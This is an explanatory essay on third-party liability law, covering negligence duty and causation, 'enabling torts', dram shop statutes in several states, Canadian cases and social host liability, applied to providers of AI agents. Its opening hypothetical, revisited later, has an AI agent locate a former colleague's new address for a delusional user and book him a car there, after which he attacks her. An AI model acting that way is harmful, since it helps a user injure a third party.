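# Third-party liability for serving AI agents to impaired or dangerous users

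## When the law makes one person answer for another's harm

Third-party liability lets an injured outsider (the third party) recover money from a supplier who served, sold or lent something to the person who caused the injury. Suppose a bartender pours another whisky for a customer who is already slurring his words, and the customer drives off and hits a cyclist. Or suppose a software company runs an AI agent, a program that carries out errands on the web, for a subscriber who has insisted for weeks that a former colleague is poisoning him. The company leaves his account open. On his instructions, the agent finds the colleague's new address and books him a car there, and he attacks her. Both victims face the difficulty that the person they want to sue is not the person who hurt them. In most American states the cyclist can sue the bar, under rules called dram shop liability, but whether the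 colleague can sue the software company is far less certain.

### The elements of negligence

Most claims of this kind are for negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) that deals with carelessness. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things. First, the defendant owed a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for someone else's safety. Second, the defendant breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done. Third, the breach caused the harm. Fourth, the plaintiff suffered actual damage, such as a broken leg or lost wages, and not just a near miss.

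Cause has two parts. The breach is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. It is a proximate cause if it was closely enough connected to the harm for the law to hold the person who committed it liable. Judges decide whether a duty exists and juries usually decide the rest, so a claim without a duty ends before a jury hears it. The cyclist would have no trouble proving damage, and little trouble proving breach if witnesses heard the slurring. Duty and cause are harder to establish because an adult's own decisions came between the whisky and the collision.

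Even the factual part of causation can defeat a claim that looks strong. Law professor Mark Geistfeld's 2001 paper *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)* gives the hypothetical example of a dealer who breaks the registration laws and sells a pistol to a robber, who then shoots someone. Without the illegal sale, the robber could probably still get a gun at a gun show or from a private seller and shoot someone anyway. On that reasoning, the dealer's carelessness often caused nothing, and a dealer who knows this has little reason to be careful. Geistfeld noted that courts had not settled whether they must reason this way. Any supplier with many competitors can try the argument, but it weakens as the wrongdoer's alternatives run out.

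### No general duty to control a stranger

Courts start from the rule that no one has a duty to control another person's conduct or to warn the people it endangers. If a bar patron says nothing as a drunk customer walks to his car, the patron owes no legal duty to a cyclist the customer then hits. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), where athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the United States Olympic Committee, among others, for failing to protect them. The claim against the committee failed because the athletes had not alleged a special relationship between the committee and either the coach or themselves. A special relationship is a tie that can oblige one person to control or protect another.

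Horvitz & Levy, the law firm that represented USA Taekwondo in the case, points to a further holding about the policy factors, including foreseeability, that California courts weigh when deciding whether to narrow an existing duty. Courts may not use those factors to establish a new duty for a defendant who did not create the risk, so foreseeing a harm does not by itself put a bystander under a duty.

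There are two main ways round the rule, and the American Law Institute has tried to state both. The institute is a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It publishes "Restatements", summaries of case law that courts often follow but are free to reject. Its Third Restatement of Torts covers physical and emotional harm in two volumes, published in 2010 and 2012.

One way around this rule is to show that the defendant helped create the risk. Under section 7 of the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, such as a bartender who pours the drinks, ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Under section 37, someone whose conduct has not created such a risk, such as a fellow drinker who only watches, owes no duty unless a court finds one of the affirmative duties the Restatement lists later.

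A duty can also arise from a special relationship. Section 41 covers relationships with the wrongdoer, including those of parents with their dependent children, custodians with the people in their custody, employers with employees whose jobs help them do harm, and mental-health professionals with their patients. The last of these comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a therapist whose patient killed a woman. Section 40 covers relationships with the victim, such as a railway's with its passengers or a school's with its pupils. According to Geistfeld, a relationship with the victim typically exposes the victim to crime and leaves the other party well placed to prevent it, while a relationship with the wrongdoer offers a chance to restrain him. The duty may be to protect the plaintiff, to warn the plaintiff, or to control the dangerous person, according to a 2025 ruling from the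 Vermont Judiciary.

Section 41's list does not include a software company and its subscriber. The drafters wrote the list as examples, so a court could add them, but it would have to find a reason to do so.

### When another person's choice breaks the chain

If the plaintiff establishes a duty, the defendant will argue that the drunk driver or attacker chose to act, and that this choice broke the causal link between supply and injury. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause.

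*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) uses a level crossing to explain Section 34 of the Restatement. A train driver carelessly fails to sound the horn, and a careless motorist bumps a waiting car onto the track, where the train hits it. Under an older approach, judges blamed only the final wrongful act, so the train driver's employer would pay nothing. Under Section 34, when someone else's independent act also contributed to the harm, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Failing to sound the horn is careless because a car may be on the track for any reason, so the train driver is liable. The jury divides the damages between him and the motorist by percentages.

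In a variation of this example, a manufacturing fault makes the car stall on the rails, and a train driver who has ample time to stop hits it on purpose, in a rage. The carmaker is not liable. A stalling engine is dangerous for several reasons, but the risk that a train driver will deliberately hit the car is not one of them. The drafters treat his appearance as a freak event, like a sinkhole opening under the car.

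The same test explains why the customer's decision to drive does not relieve the bar of liability. Serving whisky to a man who is already drunk is careless mainly because he may then drive or do something else dangerous while drunk, so his driving can hardly excuse the bar. If he went home, slept it off and a week later stabbed his brother in a quarrel over a will, the bar would owe the brother nothing, because the stabbing would not have resulted from his being drunk.

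Section 19 treats the idea as part of breach. Conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct of" someone else. In Goldberg and Zipursky's example, Owen hands his car keys to Duncan, knowing that Duncan is very drunk, and Duncan runs over Petra. No court would say that Owen had been careful towards Petra merely because Duncan was driving.

It is harder to hold a supplier liable for someone else's deliberate crime than for their carelessness. One opinion in a case before the Iowa Supreme Court (2013), about an assault on a bar's customer, repeats the drafters' caution that people have much less reason to expect crimes than to expect negligence. An older Restatement, which Geistfeld quotes, identifies two situations in which a crime does not relieve the careless party of liability. In the first, a recognisable share of people would yield to the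 temptation. In the second, few people would yield, but the place is likely to attract those who do. The software company's subscriber is an unusual man, and his attack is foreseeable because of what he has told the company about himself. The colleague's case therefore rests heavily on notice, the information that reached the supplier and should have alerted it.

### Rabin's "enabling torts", and the case against them

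Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, named this type of claim in "Enabling Torts" (DePaul Law Review, 1999). An enabling tort is a careless act that makes another person's wrong possible. Rabin's early example was *Hines v. Garrett*, a 1921 Virginia case. A conductor had put a young woman off a train at an unsafe place between stops, and strangers raped her as she walked to the station. The court accepted that a third person's independent act normally ends the first wrongdoer's responsibility, but held that this does not apply when the first wrongdoer's negligence was exposing the victim to that very act.

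Rabin justified such claims on practical grounds, citing an "inability to effectively reach the putative wrongdoer himself" through criminal law or tort, which leaves what he called a deterrence gap. A drunk man does not calculate his exposure to damages and a robber expects to get away, but a bar with a licence and an insurance policy responds to the threat of a lawsuit. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, find the same gap in the misuse of AI: users who cause harm are liable for it, but many have too little money for a judgment against them to matter. Their example is a terrorist group with an AI-assisted weapon, though an unemployed man acting on a delusion would illustrate the point equally well.

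Goldberg and Zipursky think Rabin and the drafters were wrong. They argue that sections 19, 34 and 37 together amount to a general duty to take care not to raise the risk of someone else's wrongdoing, and that courts have never accepted such a broad duty. It would expose a man to liability for co-signing a car loan for a friend with a known habit of road rage. It could also expose a website that advertises massages if a client who responds to an advertisement robs the masseuse. Courts have rejected claims against co-signers of car loans, and a federal appeals court rejected one against makers of fertiliser that terrorists had turned into a bomb. Rabin also stopped quoting *Hines* too soon. In the next sentence, the Virginia judges relied on the railway's settled duty to protect its passengers. The railway's carelessness alone would not have made it liable if the woman had not been a passenger.

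On Goldberg and Zipursky's account, a remote wrongdoer is liable on one of three narrower grounds. The first is that the conduct was dangerous whether or not anyone else misbehaved, as with the silent train. The second is that the defendant owed an affirmative duty, through a relationship or through responsibility for a dangerous possession. They place negligent entrustment, the rule that covers Owen and his keys, under this ground. The third is that the two wrongdoers were so closely joined that a court can treat them as one. Their example is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a California radio station broadcast the whereabouts of its roving presenter and offered prizes to the first listeners to reach him. Two teenagers raced each other after him, and one of them cut off another car and killed a person in it. Goldberg and Zipursky admit that the California Supreme Court held the station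 liable in broad terms, but they read the decision as resting on a narrower ground than foreseeability, namely that the station had staged the chase and kept urging its listeners on, which made it almost a participant.

Their account describes the decided cases more convincingly, and they can cite many rulings against a general duty. But a Restatement also changes the law where judges adopt it. Iowa's highest court adopted the drafters' approach in 2009. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected it in 2018 in *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, a suit over asbestos dust that a worker had carried home to his son.

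For the colleague in the opening example, the difference could decide the case. In a state that follows the drafters, she can argue that the company helped create the risk when its agent found her address, and ask a jury to decide whether that was careless. In a state that follows Goldberg and Zipursky, she needs a special relationship or an argument, like the one in *Weirum*, that the company's system took part in the attack. That argument would be hopeless against the maker of an ordinary kitchen knife, but it is less strained against a company whose software found her address and booked the car.

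### Two neighbouring kinds of liability

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party did nothing wrong. The standard example is an employer. If a doctor in a group practice injures a patient through malpractice, the practice pays, however carefully its managers hired and supervised. But an employer is not liable for what an employee does purely for his own ends, a rule restated in an opinion in the records of the South Dakota Unified Judicial System, in a case about an assault by a Pizza Hut employee. The cyclist's claim against the bar is different, because the bar does not employ its customers and the claim is about the bar's own carelessness. AI agents are a harder case because they do work on somebody's behalf. Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to agents that act for their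 designers or users. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, suggest that negligence, with vicarious liability as a fallback, may suit agents better as they grow more autonomous. Both proposals concern who pays for what the agent does wrong, whereas a claim for serving a dangerous user concerns what the user does wrong, possibly with an agent that made no mistakes.

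Strict product liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries caused by a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. In the pure form of the rule, the seller is liable even if it was careful, though many courts apply a test close to negligence for design defects. The bartender's whisky was not defective, and it would have been harmless if he had served it to a different customer. Software is harder to classify because, as Gabison and Xian observe, it resembles both a product and a service. A plaintiff might well argue that an agent with no means of noticing a user's delusions has a defective design. That argument concerns the agent as the company offers it to everybody, whereas the older supplier rules depend on the individual customer and what the supplier knew about him.

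### The parties when the supplier provides an AI agent

Weil and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that can plan and act by itself to achieve goals that a user sets. In practice, it carries out tasks over several steps, using tools, accounts or websites. For example, an agent can book a car for its user, rather than just explaining how to book one as a chatbot would.

A bar sale involves a seller, a drinker and perhaps a victim. Supplying an AI agent involves more parties. The provider is the company that runs the AI model or agent and controls users' access to it. A deployer is a business that builds on a provider's model and offers the result to its own users, as a travel site might with a booking assistant. Gabison and Xian describe a market in which many sellers of agents get their models from someone else, so provider and deployer are often different firms, though one firm can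 be both. A venue is a physical or online place, run by someone other than the user, where the agent acts, such as the marketplace where it places an order or the employer's network on which it runs. These parties have different information about the user, since a provider may hold months of conversations while the marketplace has a record of only a single purchase.

An impaired user has seriously reduced judgement, for example because of drink, mania or delusion. A dangerous user is likely to harm others. Many dangerous users are lucid, and most impaired users will never hurt anybody. The law on bars developed mainly to deal with impairment, and the law on gun sales mainly to deal with danger. The question for AI agents is whether a provider, deployer or venue that has notice that a user is impaired or dangerous should have to stop serving them or take some lesser precaution, and whether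 it should have to pay a third party the user harms if it does neither.

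## How dram shop laws hold sellers of alcohol liable

"Dram shop" is an old name for a place that sells alcohol, a dram being a measure of it. Under the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, the owner was not liable for what customers did after they left. Judges reasoned that the drinking was the proximate cause of the harm and that the sale was too remote from it. Justice Jacobs of the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed and rejected several of these rulings in *Rappaport v. Nichols* (1959). In *Fleckner v. Dionne*, a 1949 California case, a bar sold liquor to a minor who was already drunk, and he drove into the plaintiffs' car. The appeals court dismissed their claim against the bar, although the sale was illegal. A dissenting judge pointed out that courts already held people liable for lending a car to a drunk. In 1958 the Iowa Supreme Court accepted that a drunk customer might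 foreseeably hurt himself, but thought it "not at all clear" that he would drive and injure somebody else. Jacobs found the distinction unconvincing, and it is hard to disagree, since any bar with a car park can expect some of its customers to drive home.

### Statutes, *Rappaport* and the reaction

Legislatures had started to override the judges a century earlier. A Pennsylvania statute of 1854 made anyone who wrongfully supplied a minor with alcohol liable for the injuries that followed, and many other states passed "civil damage" or dram shop acts, often imposing strict liability. Temperance reformers wanted these laws largely to protect drinkers' wives and children, who went hungry when a husband spent his wages on alcohol or disabled himself. When car crash cases came later, judges who had a statute to apply had less trouble finding causation. In 1957 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held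 a bar as responsible for a drunk minor's crash as if it had damaged his steering wheel.

New Jersey had such a statute during Prohibition but repealed it in 1934, so Selma Rappaport had none to rely on when she sued four Newark taverns. One night in November 1957, Robert Nichols, who had just turned 18 and was too young to buy alcohol, drank at all four. He left the last at about 2 a.m. and some twenty minutes later crashed into a car driven by Arthur Rappaport, who died. The trial judge dismissed the claim against the taverns without a trial, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously reinstated it.

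Jacobs based the decision on ordinary negligence. A tavern keeper who serves a minor or a visibly drunk adult should foresee that the customer may hurt others, especially when people routinely drive to and from taverns. The legal ban on such sales protects the travelling public as well as the drinker, so a jury may treat a violation as evidence of negligence. The taverns argued that Nichols's driving broke the causal chain. Jacobs replied that a jury could find the driving to be a normal incident of the risk the taverns had created, which is close to the test the Restatement adopted half a century later.

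The ruling covered unlawful and careless sales by licensed businesses but did not cover private hosts. A tavern could still defend itself by showing that it had no reason to suspect the customer was underage or intoxicated. The owners complained of an "inconceivable" burden, but Jacobs replied that they could always meet it by taking due care. He added that running their businesses was a privilege and that they had long been under a strict obligation not to serve such customers.

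Courts in other states followed New Jersey, and legislatures then often narrowed the liability those courts had created. The California Supreme Court abandoned the old rule in *Vesely v. Sager* (1971). The state's legislature later overturned that case and two others and, as the Daily Journal explains in *A refresher on dram shop liability*, restored the view that drinking alcohol, not serving it, causes the injury. In *Raoger Corporation v. Barrie Myers*, a 2025 decision of the Texas Supreme Court, Justice Boyd recounts that the court first held bars liable in June 1987, for serving customers they knew or should have known were drunk. That same week, the Texas legislature passed an act with a test that was much harder to meet.

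Texas is one of 42 states with a dram shop law, according to The Texas Tribune's *When is a business to blame for over-serving* (2025). These laws differ widely, but most restrict plaintiffs more than common-law negligence did, for example by capping damages or requiring stronger evidence.

### From the sale to the damages

The plaintiff must first prove the sale, which a receipt will usually do. In New Jersey, a licensed business that lets party guests pour their own drinks counts as having served them, according to guidance for judges from the New Jersey Courts. In Texas, a shop that sells beer to a passenger has not caused the driver's crash unless the passenger interfered with the car.

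The plaintiff must then show that the bar should have refused to serve the customer. If he was under age, it may not matter whether he looked drunk. *Rappaport* treated even a minor's first drink as an unlawful sale, because one drink generally leads to others. The bar can still argue that it had no reason to doubt his age. Similarly, *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 11-100* makes a person who knowingly gets someone under 21 drunk liable if they knew or had reasonable cause to believe that the drinker was under age.

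A seller is usually liable for serving an adult only if the customer was visibly intoxicated, meaning that he showed outward signs of drunkenness a reasonable server would notice. He must show those signs when the bar serves him. If he seems fine as he orders his last drink and begins to stagger half an hour later, the requirement is not met. Good evidence therefore comes from people who were in the room. Boyd cites an earlier Texas case, *Perseus v. Canody*, in which the bar lost. Witnesses had seen a customer stumble and heard him slur his words at the bar, and one of his companions had offered to pay for a taxi.

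Causation requires that the alcohol contributed to the drunkenness and that the drunkenness contributed to the injury. If a drunk driver is waiting at a red light when a lorry hits him from behind and pushes him into a cyclist, the bar owes the cyclist nothing, because the driver's drunkenness did not contribute to the collision. Several bars can be liable for one evening's drinking, a risk the four Newark taverns faced.

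New York allows exemplary damages, which are meant to punish, in addition to compensation. In Texas, the jury assigns percentages of responsibility to the bar and the driver.

### Working back from a blood test

Often no witness can or will say how drunk the customer looked. The bartender may have served two hundred people that night, and the customer's friends may want to protect him. The plaintiff does have a blood test, but it was taken at a hospital or police station hours after the last drink. Working out how the customer looked at the bar from that result takes two inferences.

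Lawyers use the term "relation back" for estimating a person's earlier blood alcohol level from a later test. The body clears alcohol at a fairly steady rate, commonly put at about 0.015 percentage points an hour, though people vary. A driver who tests at 0.14% three hours after a crash may therefore have been at about 0.14 + (3 × 0.015), or 0.185%, when it happened. This calculation assumes that he had absorbed everything he drank by the time of the crash. If he had finished a double whisky just before leaving, he might still have been absorbing some of it, and the estimate would be too high.

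Claims tend to fail at the other inference, from the amount of alcohol to the outward signs. In a New York case, Nancy Stanley died in January 1991 when her car crossed the centre line and hit Marie Romano's. Her blood alcohol was 0.26%, more than twice the legal limit at the time. She had been to three places that evening, and colleagues who saw her at the first two said she had not seemed drunk. Romano's expert, a pathologist, calculated that Stanley must have been well over the limit at both. He added that she would have had glassy eyes, poor coordination and trouble controlling her voice, all of which a trained bartender should have recognised.

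In *Romano v. Stanley* (1997), Judge Titone accepted that a plaintiff could prove visible intoxication without an eyewitness. But a high blood alcohol reading alone would generally not be enough, because tolerance varies widely and the legislature had wanted bars to have notice before they became liable. The pathologist's affidavit was not enough either, because he specialised in autopsies and cited neither studies nor any experience of judging drunkenness in living people. The court dismissed the case against the first two bars, though better expert evidence might have prevented this. In *Sheehan v Gilray*, a New York case decided twenty years later, a forensic toxicologist who did not rely solely on the blood reading raised enough doubt for the claim to go forward.

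The Texas court was stricter in *Raoger*. Nasar Khan had been drinking at Cadot, a Dallas restaurant, and shortly after midnight he drove into the back of Barrie Myers's car, which rolled over several times. Khan's blood alcohol at 3:06 a.m. was 0.139%. He admitted to three or four drinks, but the bartender thought he would have needed eight to reach that level, and Myers's expert estimated ten to nineteen. Yet Khan, his companion and the restaurant's owner all testified that he had looked normal, and a police officer at the crash noticed nothing unusual in his speech or walk. Khan conceded that the server should have seen that he was drunk, but he, like the bartender and the expert, was reasoning from the blood test.

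Boyd held that this relied on one inference to support another. Even direct proof that a customer had drunk an "outrageous" amount would not, by itself, show how he looked to the person serving him. A blood reading could help if other evidence supported it, such as expert testimony that accounted for the customer's tolerance and accounts from witnesses who saw him visibly drunk soon after he left.

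This reading of the Texas statute is hard to fault, but it produces an odd result. The customers who show the fewest signs of intoxication are often experienced heavy drinkers, and a bar can serve them round after round without having notice that they are drunk. Whether servers can recognize the signs that do appear is a separate and serious problem.

### Four statutes

**Texas.** The Texas *Alcoholic Beverage Code* makes a bar liable only if it could see, when it served a customer, that he was "obviously intoxicated" to the point of being a clear danger to himself and others. His intoxication must also have been a proximate cause of the damage. A victim can bring no other claim against a bar for serving an adult, including one for ordinary negligence.

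A bar that fails the test may still avoid liability through a safe harbour, which protects sellers who take certain precautions. Texas law does not attribute an employee's over-service to the employer if three conditions hold: the employer requires its staff to attend an approved training course, the employee in question attended it, and the employer has not directly or indirectly encouraged the employee to break the law. An employer that meets these conditions is protected even if the bartender ignores the training. It would lose that protection if a manager told staff to keep serving customers who could no longer stand. The rule therefore gives employers a strong incentive to train staff, but a weaker one to check what they do afterwards.

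In Illinois, anyone injured by an intoxicated person may sue the licensed seller whose alcohol caused the intoxication (*235 ILCS 5/6-21*). The victim need not prove that the seller was careless, and what the bartender saw is irrelevant. The alcohol must have been a substantial factor in the intoxication, but the Illinois Courts' *Dram Shop Act* (2003), a commentary for judges instructing juries, cites a case in which two cans of beer just before a collision were enough. A landlord who knows that a tenant sells alcohol on the premises can also be liable.

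The legislature capped damages in exchange for this generosity. The Illinois Comptroller's *Dram Shop Liability Limits* (2026) sets the current maximum at $90,411.55 for each person's injury or property damage, and at $110,503.00 for a family's loss of a relative's financial support or companionship. The jury decides its award without instructions about these limits, and the cap then applies. If several bars contributed to the drunkenness, they share one cap. The victim has a year to sue, even if the victim is a child. The bar cannot reduce the award by arguing that the victim was careless, but it has a defence against someone who actively helped to get the drinker drunk, such as a friend who bought the rounds and then accepted a lift home.

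**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Compensation for injury caused by the illegal sale of intoxicating liquor* (2014) gives a claim against anyone whose unlawful sale "caused or contributed to" the intoxication. Another law defines which sales are unlawful and contains the visible-intoxication test. The legislature adopted that wording in 1986 to protect bars that had no reasonable basis for knowing a customer's condition. The test is simpler for plaintiffs than the one in Texas because they need to show only signs of drunkenness, not that those signs amounted to a clear danger.

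In California, serving an obviously intoxicated person is a misdemeanour, but it does not make the server liable to people that person injures. *Intoxicated Persons and Disorderly Premises*, from the California Department of Alcoholic Beverage Control, reproduces the section of the code that contains both rules. The main exception to the server's immunity is for selling to an obviously intoxicated minor. In 2014, the Supreme Court of California described the result as civil immunity in most situations, with a few narrow exceptions. Critics have called the scheme a patchwork of inconsistencies, but the same court upheld it as constitutional in 1981.

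### One crash in three states

Suppose a 40-year-old man drinks eight whiskies in three hours at a bar where he is a regular. He walks and talks normally throughout. Driving home with a blood alcohol level of 0.15%, he hits a pedestrian and causes $500,000 in injuries.

In Texas the pedestrian has no case against the bar. Even if the bartender admits to pouring all eight drinks, after *Raoger* that number does not prove that the man was obviously drunk when she poured them. The bar therefore does not need its safe harbour. If he had been slurring and swaying before the eighth whisky, the pedestrian would have a claim, and the bar would then invoke the safe harbour, using its training certificates as evidence.

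In Illinois, the injured woman wins her claim against the bar because its whisky made the driver drunk and he ran her over while drunk. She can collect at most $90,411.55 from the bar for her injuries, and has to pursue the driver for the remaining $410,000 or so. If her children depended on her wages, they can claim separately for that loss, up to a total of $110,503.00.

In California, the pedestrian cannot recover damages from the bar, even if the customer was obviously drunk when the bartender served him, which is a misdemeanour. She also could not recover damages from the bar if the customer were 17 but seemed sober.

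Under the Illinois approach, no one has to argue about glassy eyes or relation back. It also gives a bar a reason to care about serving an eighth drink to a customer who seems sober, which the other two states' laws do not. But the bar in this example has to pay even though its bartender may not have been careless. The cap makes that easier to accept, but it also means the pedestrian recovers less than a fifth of her losses.

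### Canada, where the number of drinks can be notice

Canadian courts came to hold commercial sellers of alcohol liable through negligence law, without a Texas-style threshold. The founding case, *Jordan House v. Menow* (1974), concerned a customer's own injuries. Menow was a regular at a hotel bar in Ontario. The staff knew how he behaved when drunk and had instructions not to serve him unless a responsible person was with him. One January night they served him anyway until he was plainly drunk, then put him out beside a busy highway in the dark and rain. A car hit him as he walked home. The Supreme Court of Canada held that because the hotel had served him knowing his habits, it owed him a duty to see that he got home safely. The hotel could have called a taxi, telephoned his employer or given him a room. The court upheld the trial judge's equal division of fault among Menow, the hotel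 and the driver.

*Stewart v. Pettie* (1995) extended the duty to third parties. Stuart Pettie went to a dinner theatre in Edmonton with his wife, his sister Gillian Stewart and Gillian's husband. He drank between five and seven double rums and showed no sign of it. Afterwards, the four discussed in the car park whether he was fit to drive and decided he was. He lost control on an icy road, and Gillian was paralysed.

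The court took the opposite position from Texas on notice. One waitress had served the table all evening and kept a running tab, so she knew how much Pettie had drunk. The theatre could not avoid responsibility by saying he looked sober, because it should have known from the number of drinks that he was becoming intoxicated. Justice Major observed that it would make little sense to excuse a bar merely because a customer hides his drunkenness well.

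The theatre still won, because Pettie's wife and sister had drunk nothing and the staff could reasonably assume that one of them would drive or find another way home. The theatre would have been negligent if it had done nothing about a foreseeable risk to someone else, but over-serving a customer was not negligent in itself. A Canadian court could find that the bar in the eight-whisky example had notice, and would then ask whether the bar had any reason to think that the man would not drive. If he had come alone and left with his car keys in his hand, the pedestrian would have a good claim, and damages would not be capped as they are in Illinois.

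### Whether the laws reduce road deaths

The fullest evidence comes from *Effects of Dram Shop Liability and Enhanced Overservice Law Enforcement Initiatives* (2011), which Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues wrote for the Community Guide, an American series of assessments of public health measures. The review covers eleven studies of dram shop liability, all but one of which used statistical models to compare American states over several years. Six measured deaths in alcohol-related crashes, and the median reduction associated with liability was 6.4%, with results from 3.7% to 11.3%. In two other studies, which measured all road deaths, the median reduction was 4.8%.

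The six studies' results all point the same way, but the studies cover many of the same states in the same years, so they are weaker evidence than six studies of different crashes would be. Only two looked at binge drinking, and the declines they found, 1.2% and 2.4%, were too small to distinguish from chance. If liability works by making bars cut people off, we would expect a larger decline. Bars may instead be calling taxis for drunk customers, or the surveys may be too crude to detect the change.

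The harder problem is to separate liability from everything else that states did about drunk driving. Where a study had figures from before and after a law, and from places without it, the reviewers calculated the effect like this:

(deaths with the law, after ÷ deaths without it, after) ÷ (deaths with the law, before ÷ deaths without it, before) − 1

If both groups of states start with 100 deaths, and deaths fall to 80 where the law came in and to 90 elsewhere, the effect is (80 ÷ 90) ÷ (100 ÷ 100) − 1, a reduction of about 11%. The comparison removes the effect of changes common to both groups, such as safer cars, but not the effect of police checkpoints that the first group introduced in the same year as the law. Most of the researchers adjusted for other alcohol policies, according to the Community Preventive Services Task Force, the independent panel behind the Community Guide. But adjustment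 works poorly when a state introduces several measures together, and in the 1980s many states were raising the drinking age and toughening penalties while lawsuits against bars were spreading.

The eleventh study avoids some of this by looking at sudden events. In 1983 and 1984, families of people killed in crashes filed two heavily publicised suits against bars in Texas. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which very often involve alcohol, then fell by an estimated 6.6% and 5.3%. The suits came three years or more before the Texas Supreme Court first held that bars could be liable, so if the estimates are right, the fear of being sued changed behaviour. The study covers only one state, and something else may have happened there at the same time.

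The task force judged the evidence strong enough to conclude that dram shop liability reduces harm. It also warned, in *Alcohol Excessive Consumption*, that most of the studies predate the late 1990s, and that states have since added caps, short deadlines and heavier burdens of proof, which may weaken the effect. The 6.4% is therefore a fair estimate of liability's effect in its first decades, but a poor guide to the effect of the present Texas statute.

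New Mexico tried a related measure when it stepped up enforcement of its ban on serving drunk customers. *Enhanced Enforcement of Laws to Reduce Alcohol Overservice Among Licensed Establishments* (Tomedi, Roeber and colleagues, 2018) compared binge drinking in bars with binge drinking in places such as homes. Among people who binged in licensed premises, the share who had eight or more drinks fell from 42.1% in 2004–2005 to 22.6% in 2007–2008. Among those who binged elsewhere, it hardly changed. A general campaign against drinking should have affected both groups, so the enforcement probably caused some of the decline. However, the study measured reported drinking rather than deaths, and the threat to bars came from inspectors rather than from lawsuits by victims.

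### What insurance does to the claim

In most of these lawsuits, the seller has liability insurance. A small bar could not pay for a lifetime of nursing care out of its takings, so without insurance a victim might collect little more from the bar than from the driver. Illinois requires sellers to have liability insurance to get a liquor licence, according to Zayed Law Offices, a law firm in the state. The caps help make that insurance affordable by limiting what an insurer might have to pay on any one claim. If the pedestrian's own health insurer has paid her hospital bill, it may sue the bar in her place to get the money back, and the bar's insurer may then have to pay.

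Insurance may also weaken the incentive that liability gives bars to be careful. An owner whose insurer pays every claim has less to lose from serving a drunk customer, unless the insurer raises the premium after a claim or requires trained staff. Rammohan and colleagues raised this possibility but found no evidence on whether insurance has this effect.

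## Why private hosts are mostly spared

Dram shop liability falls on businesses. A private person who provides alcohol to guests without selling it is a social host, and in most American states a pedestrian hit by a drunk adult guest has no claim against the host. The pedestrian's injuries are the same whether the driver got drunk in a bar or in a friend's kitchen, so treating hosts differently needs a justification. New Jersey's highest court rejected the argument for sparing hosts in 1984, while Canada's accepted much of it in 2006.

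### *Kelly v. Gwinnell*

Donald Gwinnell drove Joseph Zak home and stayed for an hour or two. Gwinnell, Zak and Zak's wife all said that Gwinnell drank two or three scotches there. Zak walked him to his car, chatted with him and watched him drive away. About twenty-five minutes later, Zak phoned to check that Gwinnell had got home and learned that he had collided head-on with a car driven by Marie Kelly. Gwinnell's blood alcohol was 0.286%. Kelly's expert concluded that he had drunk the equivalent of thirteen drinks and must have shown unmistakable signs of intoxication at the Zaks' house.

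The lower courts dismissed the claim against the Zaks because their guest was an adult. In *Kelly v. Gwinnell* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1984), six of the seven judges reinstated it. Taking the facts in Kelly's favour, Chief Justice Wilentz found all the usual elements of negligence. Zak had kept serving a visibly drunk man who he knew would have to drive home. Wilentz thought the law should treat this like lending a car to a drunk.

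Wilentz rejected the argument that hosts should be spared because, unlike bars, they do not profit from alcohol. He replied that the duty comes with "control of the liquor supply", whatever the motive for pouring. He accepted that the ruling might make parties less relaxed, but thought the gain justified this. Lawyers on both sides had told the court that ordinary homeowners' insurance would probably cover such claims. A couple with too little insurance might lose their house, but he doubted that this was out of proportion to an innocent person's death. He also did not require proof that the rule would reduce drunk driving, since nobody suggests abolishing the duty to drive carefully because crashes still happen.

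The ruling covers a host who personally serves a guest, knowing that the guest is drunk and will soon drive. Wilentz left it to later cases to decide whether a host is liable when the party is crowded, when guests serve each other, or when the host is also drunk.

Justice Garibaldi, the lone dissenter, did not expect those limits to hold. She thought a bartender, who sees drunk people every day, usually stays sober and hands over each drink, could judge intoxication more easily than a host who is busy, often drinks too and lets guests help themselves. A host might even escape liability by getting too drunk to notice a guest's condition. A host who does notice may have to refuse his boss a drink without a bouncer to help, and the majority had not explained whether he must use force to stop the boss from driving. Her main objection was that a bar can spread the cost of liability among its customers,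 while a household bears it alone. She would have left the matter to the legislature, which could cap a host's damages or require victims to seek compensation from the driver first.

Little of this applies to the Zaks, who had one guest and served him themselves. But Garibaldi identified a weakness in the evidence. The majority inferred from the blood test that the Zaks "must have known" Gwinnell was getting drunk, and courts in New York and Texas later refused to accept that kind of inference on its own. No jury decided the point, because the case settled on the day the trial began, in February 1985, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. Kelly, who had broken her ankle and jaw and lost six teeth, received $72,500 from the Zaks and $100,000 from Gwinnell, the limit of his car insurance.

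### The legislature's answer

Legislatures in other states had responded to similar rulings by protecting hosts. California gave them immunity soon after its Supreme Court had held them liable. Minnesota's court had applied to hosts a statute about selling or giving liquor, so in 1977 the legislature deleted the words "or giving". Both examples come from a report by the New Jersey Commission on Alcoholic Beverage Liability (1985). The commission, which the state's legislature set up in response to *Kelly*, did not recommend immunity. It wanted a clear limit on liability, partly because the insurer Allstate reported that eight of its nine pending cases against hosts were attempts to extend the ruling.

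The resulting statute, the New Jersey Legislature's *Exclusive civil remedy* (1987), lets a victim sue the host of an adult guest only if the host "willfully and knowingly" provided the alcohol. The guest must have been visibly intoxicated, either in the host's presence or in circumstances that showed reckless disregard for others. The commission had suggested the second possibility to cover absent hosts, such as parents who buy the alcohol for a grown-up child's party and leave for the night. The host must also have failed to take reasonable care to avoid a foreseeable risk, and the injury must come from the guest's negligent use of a vehicle. If a drunk guest punches someone, the statute gives the victim no claim against the host.

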